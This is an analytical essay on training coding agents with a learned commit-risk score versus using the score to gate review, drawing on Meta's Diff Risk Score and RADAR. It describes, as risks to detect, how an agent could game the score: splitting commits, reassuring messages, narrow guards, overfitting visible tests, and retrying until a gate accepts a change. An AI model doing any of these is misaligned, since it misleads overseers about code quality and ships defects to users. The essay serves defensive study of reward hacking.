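Each of these remedies leaves some behaviors unchecked, so a trainer has to find out which weaknesses a particular score has. Some of that work can happen before training. The rest is tracking the agent's behavior during training, checking real outcomes once people use its code, and retraining the predictor without making it worse. No one appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a commit-risk score. The evidence for its steps comes from experiments with other learned rewards and from studies of agents' pull requests, and the commit examples are calculations rather than experimental results.

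### Pairs of changes with a known ranking

A predictor's AUC on past commits is a poor guide to how it will rank several attempts at one task. A more direct test uses pairs of changes where the trainer knows which one is better. Arunkumar and colleagues measure selection error, the probability that a proxy gives the higher reward to the worse of two candidates, with ties counted as half an error. A perfect reward has a selection error of 0, and one that ignores quality has 0.5.

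Such pairs are easy to make for code. The trainer can take a correct change, plant a small bug in a copy, and confirm with a test that only the copy fails. The trainer can then split the faulty copy into eight commits to test whether splitting hides the bug. Every recorded bug fix also forms a pair with its reversal. These pairs allow the change-by-change comparison that was missing from the ReDef experiments. A third kind pairs a full fix with a narrow guard, as in the parser example.

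The table shows how a score based only on lines added, like LApredict, would do on these pairs if the planted bug doesn't change the number of lines.

| Better change | Worse change | Selection error, mean over commits | Selection error, task-level diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound change in one commit | Same change with a planted bug, in eight commits | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fix that adds a three-line check | Its reversal, which deletes the check | 1 | 1 |
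| Full parser fix | Guard in one caller | 1 | 1 |
| Sound change with a plain message | Same change with a planted bug and a reassuring message | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scoring the task-level diff turns the first error into a tie but doesn't correct the other pairs. Tests can correct some of them. If the reward is 0 whenever a test fails, and a test covers the missing check, the fix always scores higher than its reversal. The trainer should therefore audit the complete reward the agent will receive, not just the risk score.

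Results should be reported separately for each category of pairs. Suppose a reward errs on 5% of the pairs in four categories and on 80% in a fifth. If the categories are equal in size, the overall selection error is 20%, which hides the one behavior that training would reinforce. Each category also needs enough pairs. With 200 pairs, an observed error of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

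The direction of the errors also matters. A reward is generous if it is higher than the true reward on average, and strict if it is lower. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure the difference directly because they could compute the true reward. Nobody knows the true risk of a commit, but if nobody reviews the commits, two ways of committing the same final code must have the same risk. Any increase in reward from splitting the code or rewording the commit message is therefore generosity. In the splitting example, the increase was 0.24 when the trainer averaged risk over commits.

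### Does the audit predict what training will do?

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this in their access-control experiment, where models explained decisions instead of writing code. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role or where the data was going, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program could check every combination to determine exactly which features settled a decision. The true reward was high when an explanation named those features and no others.

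The researchers audited several faulty rewards before training on them. For each of 60 requests, they wrote explanations of known quality, including a correct one, a half-complete one and one that named all ten features. The reward that checked only whether the named features were enough had a selection error of 0.208. During training, this reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead gave a true reward of 0.871.

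The next table includes more of the rewards. Its selection errors come from a second audit, which used requests like those in training. Two values in the last column are from two separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Direction | True reward afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but for a policy missing one rule | 0.066 | Strict | 0.875, 0.840 |
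| Language model identifies the named features | 0.090 | Strict | 0.865 |
| Random reading errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | Strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random reading errors on 30% of features | 0.351 | Strict | 0.641 |
| Named features are enough | 0.209 | Generous | 0.667, 0.639 |
| No penalty for extra features | 0.193 | Generous | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | Generous | 0.714 |

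Rewards with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm. At around 0.2, random and generous errors reduced quality by about the same amount, but only the generous errors hid the loss. With random errors, the reward scores were even lower than the true ones, so a trainer would have seen that the run was going badly.

The reward for a correct decision had the highest selection error and did less damage than most of the others. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all attempts received the same reward in 137 of the 150 training steps, and those steps taught the model nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues take this into account with the formula

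$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u.$$

Damage is the shortfall in true reward compared with training on the exact reward, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of steps in which attempts received different rewards. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for generous rewards and 0.77 for strict ones. In the first run with the "enough features" reward, $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives a damage of 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. However, the researchers fitted the formula to these runs after the runs had finished.

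The coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175 when the researchers repeated the work with different training software. Generous errors still did more damage per unit than strict ones, but the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. In the ten repeat runs with the "enough features" reward, the damage was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Differences in numerical precision, number of trainable parameters and length of training did not explain the gap.

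The damage did rise, from 0.017 to 0.087, when the researchers gave one model a stronger start, so a weak model may be unable to exploit a reward that a stronger model can exploit. The largest model they trained had four billion parameters. A trainer can use selection error to find faults in a reward and compare versions of it, but these results aren't enough to set a safe threshold or forecast how much quality a run will lose.

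### Signals to track during the run

An audit tests only for behaviors that someone thought of. During training, the trainer can look for others by measuring what the agent does on a fixed set of tasks at every checkpoint. The set is fixed because a different mix of tasks would change most of these measurements.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per task | They increase while the task-level diff stays the same size | The agent commits after each tested step |
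| Lines and files changed per task | They fall on tasks that need broad changes | The agent has stopped making unneeded edits |
| Editing rate, the share of attempts that change any code | It falls, as it did when Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits | More requests really are unclear |
| Unfinished work, such as callers left broken | It increases as the risk score falls | The agent attempts tasks it used to give up on |

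Several measures together can show whether a target is being gamed, even though no single one can. He and colleagues had to judge whether developers with a target for merged pull requests were just splitting their work into smaller ones. Splitting alone would have left the number of lines each developer changed the same, but the researchers estimate that lines grew about 2.2 times and pull requests about 1.8 times. A response to the target should also have appeared soon after the announcement, but each developer's output rose only after that developer began using AI. He and colleagues treat these checks as evidence against gaming, not as proof that the extra code was valuable.

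The trainer can also check which behaviors get more reward, since training should make those more common. *The Verification Horizon* reports this check for an agent built by the Qwen developers, which passed the tests in 60.0% of attempts overall. The agent overfitted to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 51.6% of those passed. It looked up the original solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed, so training would reinforce this behavior even though it was rarer. For a risk score, the trainer can check whether attempts with more commits or fewer files get more reward than other attempts at the same task.

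General measures of length can miss the problem. In Arunkumar and colleagues' first run with the "enough features" reward, the average explanation named more features (7.5, up from 6.0) but used fewer words (57, down from 65). The faults found in the audit are a better guide to what to measure.

### Hidden tests and human review

Behavioral measures show that the agent has changed, but not whether its code has become worse. To judge whether the code is worse, the trainer needs tests that are never used in the reward and reviewers who never see the score.

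Tests submitted with a change are a weak check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. In 14 of the 30, new tests aimed at the changed lines revealed a change in behavior that the description didn't mention. For 28 of the fixes, the researchers also ran the submitted tests on the old code. In 17 cases the tests passed there too, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. A hidden test should therefore fail on the original code and pass on a correct solution. The Qwen developers require both before they use a test as a reward.

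An overall score on the hidden tests can also conceal a fault. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model that named too many features on 80 new requests under real authorization policies. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models they compared, because it named nearly every relevant feature, but its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest. A coding agent that writes narrow fixes could similarly pass more tests overall while failing most of the tests that cover other callers, so the trainer should report results by kind of test.

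Human review works best when reviewers check a random sample of the code without knowing which version of the agent wrote it. Ordinary approvals are less informative. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI use grew, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

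The trainer should decide before training starts what result would end the run. If an agent's risk score keeps improving while its results on hidden tests get worse, the agent is overoptimizing the score, whatever the cause.

### How many tasks a comparison of real outcomes needs

The final test is whether the agent's merged code causes fewer problems than the code of an otherwise identical agent trained without the risk score. This takes many tasks, because problems are uncommon. To detect a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

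$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For revert rates of 4% and 5%, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.0859 / 0.0001$, or about 6,700 tasks per group.

| Outcome | Rate without the score | Rate with the score | Tasks per group |
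|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| Reverts | 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| Reverts | 11.5% | 9.2% | 2,750 |
| Outages | 0.2% | 0.16% | 176,000 |

The 11.5% comes from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which followed merged pull requests in public repositories for 90 days and found that 11.5% of those written by people were reverted. The rates for five coding agents ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. Claude Code's rate was 10.5%, but it came from only 267 pull requests. The 95% interval for Claude Code's odds of a revert, relative to people's, ran from 0.60 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with either a large improvement or a clear deterioration.

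Kraishan's figures do not show which agent writes safer code, because users chose which agent got each task. A trainer comparing two agents can avoid this problem by assigning incoming tasks to them at random. Kraishan's count of reverts is also approximate, because it relies on the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. It misses rewrites that those messages don't mention and may include reverts of other changes to that file.

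The comparison should count tasks rather than commits. If an agent splits a task into eight commits and developers revert one of them, the revert rate is 12.5% per commit but 100% per task. A growing volume of work can also make reverts look rarer by diluting their share of all pull requests, as He and colleagues warn. At their company, revert pull requests per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Following each merged task for a fixed period avoids this distortion.

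Tasks in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so more tasks are needed. With 50 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$, from 6,700 to about 13,300 tasks per group.

How long to wait is harder to decide. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes Cabral and colleagues, who found median discovery delays usually near or below 90 days and considered a 90-day wait a good compromise. Zeng and colleagues found median times to a fix of at least 243 days, which suggests a longer wait. If a 90-day wait revealed only half the defects, true rates of 5% and 4% would appear as 2.5% and 2%, and each group would need about 13,800 tasks to detect the difference, even if outcomes within each repository were uncorrelated.

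### When a better agent makes the scorer look worse

Once outcomes arrive, developers can measure the predictor's accuracy on the agent's own work. A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the predictor needs retraining, because accuracy can also fall when the agent improves. In Cieślak and Łubiński's answer-format example, such an improvement lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.51. Their formula shows how this happens.

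Suppose success requires two conditions, $F$ and $M$, and a scorer checks only $F$. Let $q$ be the share of failures that satisfy $F$ and fail only because of $M$. The scorer's AUC at predicting overall success is then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the score ranks a success above a failure that violates $F$, which is the task it is meant for. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the same probability for failures that satisfy $F$. An exact check of $F$ has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$. It gives successes and failures that satisfy $F$ the same score, so $A_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac12$ and the AUC is $1 - q/2$. In the answer-format example, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96, so the AUC of even an exact format check would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

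Suppose a coding agent's attempt succeeds only if it completes the task and introduces no defect. If 40% of failed attempts early in training are incomplete but free of new defects, a perfect defect-risk score separates failures from successes with an AUC of 0.80. If training then removes most new defects, so that 90% of the remaining failures are only incomplete, the same score has an AUC of 0.55.

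Choosing the scorer with the higher AUC could then be a mistake. Suppose a second scorer is worse at detecting new defects, with an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0.8, but picks up some signs of unfinished work, with an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.7. Its AUC is 0.76 early on, below the perfect score's 0.80, but 0.71 later, when the perfect score's has fallen to 0.55. A trainer who chose by AUC at that later point would replace a perfect detector of defects with a worse one.

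A falling AUC can also mean that the policy has learned to exploit the scorer. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a generator produced engine designs that the scorer rated as almost certainly feasible (0.9999), but only 1.8% of them were. To tell the two cases apart, the trainer has to test the scorer on the failures it is supposed to detect. If the agent rarely produces those failures, finding enough of them requires labeling many others. At $q = 0.96$, a random sample of 100 labeled failures contains about four relevant ones. The pairs built before training avoid this problem because they don't change with the policy.

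### Retraining without losing old knowledge

The predictor will probably need some retraining. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding model improves, and a predictor fitted to human commits starts with no training data from the agent. But retraining only on the agent's latest work can make the predictor lose its ability to detect mistakes the agent no longer makes.

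Cieślak and Łubiński demonstrated this with language models that designed signal-processing programs for heart recordings. Each design had to stay within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory, and a scorer, either a small neural network or a set of decision trees, predicted whether it did. After training, the language models rarely broke the limits. The researchers then retrained the scorers in three ways and tested them on designs the language models had produced before training. The table gives the scorers' AUC at detecting designs that broke the limits.

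| Data for retraining the scorer | Llama, neural | Llama, trees | Phi, neural | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New designs, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labeled by whether they met the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old designs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

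Labels for overall success did the most damage because they trained the scorer on failures unrelated to the limits. When these scorers were used to choose the best of 16 designs, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Correct labels alone were not always enough, since the new designs included so few violations to learn from. Adding old designs, with their failures, prevented the loss. The scorers were small and the limits were fixed rules, so the size of the effect may differ for a predictor based on a language model.

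Keeping old data also helped in experiments with chatbot rewards. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining a reward model and then training a policy on it, and they treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. Retraining on data from all rounds gave much higher true scores than retraining on only the newest data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each policy from the original model was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

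The retraining data for a commit-risk predictor should therefore include the original human commits, the failures of earlier agents, and recent work. Recent commits need the same waiting period as old ones before they count as clean, though *IRJIT* (2022) explains that a commit can be labelled defective before the wait ends if someone finds a defect. If a trainer labels last week's agent commits as clean when defects in the human commits have had years to surface, the predictor will learn that the agent's habits are safe. This follows from how commits get their labels, but no one has measured it in such a retraining loop. After each round of retraining, the trainer should repeat the paired audit with pairs kept out of the training data.

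*ExecuCritic* keeps updating its critic on the coding model's latest output instead of relying on old data. For every prompt, the coding model writes eight programs, tests label each one, and the critic learns to predict the results, rank passing programs above failing ones and name the type of failure. The correlation between the critic's ranking and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71 during training. With this joint training, the coding model's average pass rate on six benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 46.2% when the critic was trained first and the coding model afterward.

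This is consistent with Cieślak and Łubiński's result. The *ExecuCritic* critic is meant to predict the overall test result, which is also what its labels record, and it most needs to detect the current coder's mistakes. The published checks do not measure whether it still detected mistakes that the coder had stopped making. The method also needs a correct label for every program before the next update. Tests can provide these labels in time, but defects found later cannot.

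## Training on the score or using it to route changes for review

Meta has used a commit-risk score on live code since at least 2023, though no published account describes Meta training an agent on it. Meta uses the score to help decide which changes a person must review, which is known as gating. Informing reviewers, gating changes and training agents all require the same prediction, but they give authors and agents very different incentives to lower the score.

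| Use of the score | Effect of a lower score | Attempts to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing reviewers | A reviewer may look less closely | Few, and a person can ignore the score |
| Gating | The change skips a review once it is below the threshold | One per submission, or more if the author can resubmit |
| Training reward | The agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever lowered the score | Tens of thousands in one run |

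If the score is used only to route changes for review, lowering it further brings no benefit once a change is below the review threshold. Training on the score rewards every further reduction unless the trainer adds a cap.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates the probability that a submitted code change (a "diff") will cause a production incident, a fault serious enough to affect users. Its training labels come from Meta's incident reviews instead of SZZ. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older one is a logistic regression on measures such as the change's size, the number of files, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same files. The newer one is a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which Meta first trained further on its own code changes and then fine-tuned on the title, test plan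 and code of past changes, each followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if not. For a new change, the score is the probability the model assigns to "1".

In a test on later changes, flagging the riskiest 5% caught 26.2% of the changes that caused incidents, compared with 18.7% for the regression. Flagging half of all changes caught 88.5%, compared with 84.6%. Only 0.17% of the test changes caused incidents, so even among the riskiest 5%, only about one in 110 did. That is accurate enough to justify extra review, but a reward based on the score would also penalize the 109 changes that caused no incident.

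The developers also resampled the training data so that one change in six had caused an incident. If the model fits those data well, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real incident probability of about 1%. This doesn't affect Meta's gates, which use percentiles, but a reward based on the output would need the same correction as one from a model trained on balanced classes.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report the results of using an earlier regression model to gate code changes at Meta. Meta used to block most changes during sensitive periods such as holidays. In the winter of 2023 it held back only the riskiest 16%, and developers could still merge some of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, developers merged 42% more changes and incidents fell by 52%. The comparison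 uses real incidents rather than risk scores, but anything else that changed at Meta between the two winters could have contributed. Kurup and colleagues propose the same use for Prime Video's predictor but had not yet tried it during live events.

Mockus and colleagues also found that more reviewers and higher test coverage raised the predicted risk, probably because engineers test and review code more carefully when they already suspect trouble. The team decided not to deploy a model that seemed to favor cutting tests or reviews, and switched to highly correlated inputs that were easier to explain. Training an agent to lower the original score would push it to make those cuts, even though a developer can recognize them as absurd. The new inputs are also only correlated with risk, so an agent could exploit them too.

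### RADAR: the score as one gate among several

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) merges some changes at Meta without any human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while reviewers fell behind. Many of the agents' changes come from runbooks, which are preset prompts for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. A runbook's change has to meet all of these requirements:

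| Check | Requirement for a runbook's change |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | It touches no open-source code and no code that requires additional reviews |
| Diff Risk Score | It is among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on an approved list |
| Language-model review | The model is at least 8 out of 10 confident, puts every edit in a safe category and finds no sign of risk |
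| Track record | Over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no incidents, had few reverts and rejections, and merged a minimum number of changes |
| Daily limit | The runbook stays within a cap of 10 to 2,000 changes |

Human-written changes face a stricter default threshold and must be among the safest 5%. Adams and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may be because runbooks do narrow, repetitive work. Organizations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score effectively no longer applies to them.

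The track record is the only one of these checks that uses real outcomes, which an agent can't improve by rewording a change. But it is weak evidence for small runbooks. At an incident rate of 0.17%, a runbook that merges 100 changes has an 84% chance of causing no incidents. Sixty days is also much shorter than the median times to a fix that Zeng and colleagues found.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates do not show that its review is safer than a person's. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safer half of all changes caused 11.5% of the incidents, which makes that half's incident rate about one eighth that of the riskier half. A gate that admits the safest 50% would therefore produce a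 large difference even if the later checks caught nothing. The language-model review narrows the selection further, since the categories it treats as safe include formatting, comments and dead-code removal.

The choice of denominator may also make the result look better than it is. Adams and colleagues divided by the number of reviewed changes, but RADAR did not merge 38% of those. If none of that 38% was merged some other way, and the rates for other changes count only merged ones, the true ratios are about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

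Adams and colleagues state that the assignment was not random and that their estimate is not causal. They add that experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgment is closer to the right comparison, but it was made in hindsight. Sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers would directly test whether human review prevents incidents.

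Meta also relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and both rates stayed low. But other rules may have changed at the same time, and Adams and colleagues do not give separate rates for before and after the change.

### Did defects fall, or only the score?

Meta has also run a randomized trial on high-risk changes, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% over five weeks and randomly assigned about half of them to a new workflow. In that workflow, the review tool added a recommended reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge the change without resolving the risk, though the author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

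With the new workflow, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher in relative terms. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report the shares themselves. Reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments, authors abandoned 13.09% more changes, and the time from submission to merging rose by 0.45%.

The results don't include incidents or reverts, so they don't show whether defects fell. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the lower score is a model output rather than an observed outcome. Code authors may well have fixed real problems, since they also submitted more revisions. But they had another reason to lower the score, because a change below the threshold no longer needed the extra reviewer. Moving part of a change into a separate submission could also have lowered the score.

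Abandonment could also explain some of the increase, because the measure covers only merged versions. For it to explain the whole increase, authors would normally have to abandon about 40% of these changes, and all the additional abandoned ones would have to be high-risk, so it is probably a minor factor.

Counting incidents might not have settled the question. Abreu and colleagues' figures imply that about 0.9% of the riskiest changes cause incidents, which is about 70 incidents in each half of the trial. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall in incidents of about 40% or more. Detecting a 20% fall would have taken about 25 weeks instead of five.

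### How a gate becomes a target

Meta already asks developers to lower the score in some cases. Abreu and colleagues explain that when the gate blocks a change during a freeze, the developer can wait, ask for an exception or modify the change to "reduce its risk score". The review tool lists actions that would lower it. In a 2025 post about the score, Meta announced plans for AI agents that generate changes to mitigate risk, and an agent can revise and resubmit far more often than a person can.

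An agent that retries until a gate accepts its change is doing a form of best-of-n sampling, with the gate as the scorer. If the gate accepts a share $a$ of the agent's attempts, keeping the first accepted one gives a policy with a KL divergence from the original of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{a}.$$

This is 0.69 nats for a gate that accepts half of the attempts and 3.0 nats for one that accepts a twentieth. More retries can't push the policy further than this, so a gate exerts less pressure than a reward without a cap. It can still let through many more defects. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyze the cost of such loops. The probability that the accepted change is defective is

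$$P(\text{defective}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{defective and accepted})}{P(\text{accepted})}.$$

For one task with independent attempts, this probability doesn't depend on the number of tries. Across many tasks it rises with more tries, because the easy tasks pass early and leave the hard ones to retry.

As an illustration, suppose an agent has 100 tasks, half easy and half hard. Its attempts are sound 90% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. The gate accepts 60% of sound attempts and 20% of defective ones, and any task without an accepted attempt goes to a human reviewer.

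| Tries allowed | Merged without review | Of these, defective | Defective share | Sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 9 | 21% | 58 |
| 2 | 64 | 15 | 24% | 36 |
| 5 | 90 | 25 | 28% | 10 |
| 10 | 98 | 29 | 30% | 2 |

With ten tries, the gate lets through three times as many defects and sends almost nothing to a reviewer, although its accuracy on each attempt is unchanged. If a merged defect does twice as much harm as a sound change does good, and tasks sent to a reviewer count as zero, two tries are best.

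Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), where they used unit tests to decide which solutions to accept. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and slowly for others. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

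A smaller, more recent experiment gives mixed evidence on whether answers accepted after retries are worse. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two models each tried 72 tasks, stopping on a task once an answer passed the public tests. Of Ornith's 54 first answers that passed, 17 failed the final tests. By subtraction, so did 8 of the 15 that passed on a later try. For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13, so its later answers were no worse.

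A stricter gate can withstand retries. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes separate verifier agents that sent their rejections back to the coding agents as feedback. Every verifier reduced the share of delivered solutions that cheated, several to zero or nearly zero, though even the strictest ones also rejected genuine solutions. In the example above, a gate that accepted only 1% of defective attempts would let through about three defects even with unlimited tries. Meta's score is far less accurate than that, since the half of changes it rated safest still contained 11.5% of those that caused incidents. In the same verifier experiments, most verifiers accepted more cheating when they could see that a solution had passed the default tests, so it may be safer to hide the risk score from a language-model reviewer.

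RADAR avoids the worst of this. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's coding agent retries after build, test and static-analysis errors, but a change that fails a RADAR check goes to human review. A team that allows retries after a failed risk check should at least record them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping each verdict fixed and giving every corrected change a new identity, so that a later pass can't overwrite an earlier failure.

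### Training on the changes that got through

A gate also becomes a training signal if developers fine-tune the agent on merged changes. The agent then learns to imitate whatever the gate accepted, including defects the gate missed. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this problem with any training data filtered by an imperfect check.

With a fixed threshold, the pressure would fade because the agent would soon pass almost every time, but a percentile threshold can keep tightening. Mockus and colleagues set theirs by scoring three to six months of past changes and finding the value that a chosen share of them exceeded. Suppose the agent wrote most of those changes, and developers reset a 50% threshold before each round of fine-tuning. Each round would keep only the safer-looking half of the agent's new output. After seven rounds, the policy would have moved 4.9 nats, more than the 4.6 it takes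 to split every change in the earlier example. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no company has reported such a loop.

### When training on the score is defensible

The best argument for using the score as a reward is that it gives immediate feedback on every attempt, whereas incidents are too rare and come too late. The score also helps when all the attempts at a task pass the tests, because the test results then give the training algorithm nothing to compare. Using the score only to route changes for review can send a defective change to a reviewer, but it doesn't train the agent to write fewer defects. A learned score that predicted test results helped Shum and colleagues' agents.

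The difficulty is that where tests are thin, nothing corrects the score either. Training on it is defensible as an experiment if the trainer meets these conditions:

- No failing or unfinished attempt can earn more than one that passes the tests.
- The score applies to the task-level diff, and the agent can't influence the author, history or message inputs.
- The reward stops rising once the risk is as low as that of a reference solution.
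- The complete reward ranks known pairs correctly in every category, including a narrow guard against a full fix.
- A different predictor, or a person, gates the finished agent's changes.
- The trainer compares real outcomes with those of an agent trained without the score, on randomly assigned tasks, before relying on the result.

The separate gate is necessary because training on a gate's score can make that gate useless. In the example with 100 tasks, 45 first attempts are defective and the gate lets nine of them through. If training taught the agent to get every change accepted without reducing the number of defective changes, all 45 would get through.

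RADAR's language-model review would be a risky reward for a similar reason. It classifies defensive additions as safe, so in the parser example it would probably accept the guard in one caller more readily than the full fix, which changes behavior in seven files.

A team that can't meet these conditions can still use the score to decide which changes need review. It should give the agent one try per change and send a random sample of the accepted changes to reviewers anyway, to measure how often defective changes are accepted.
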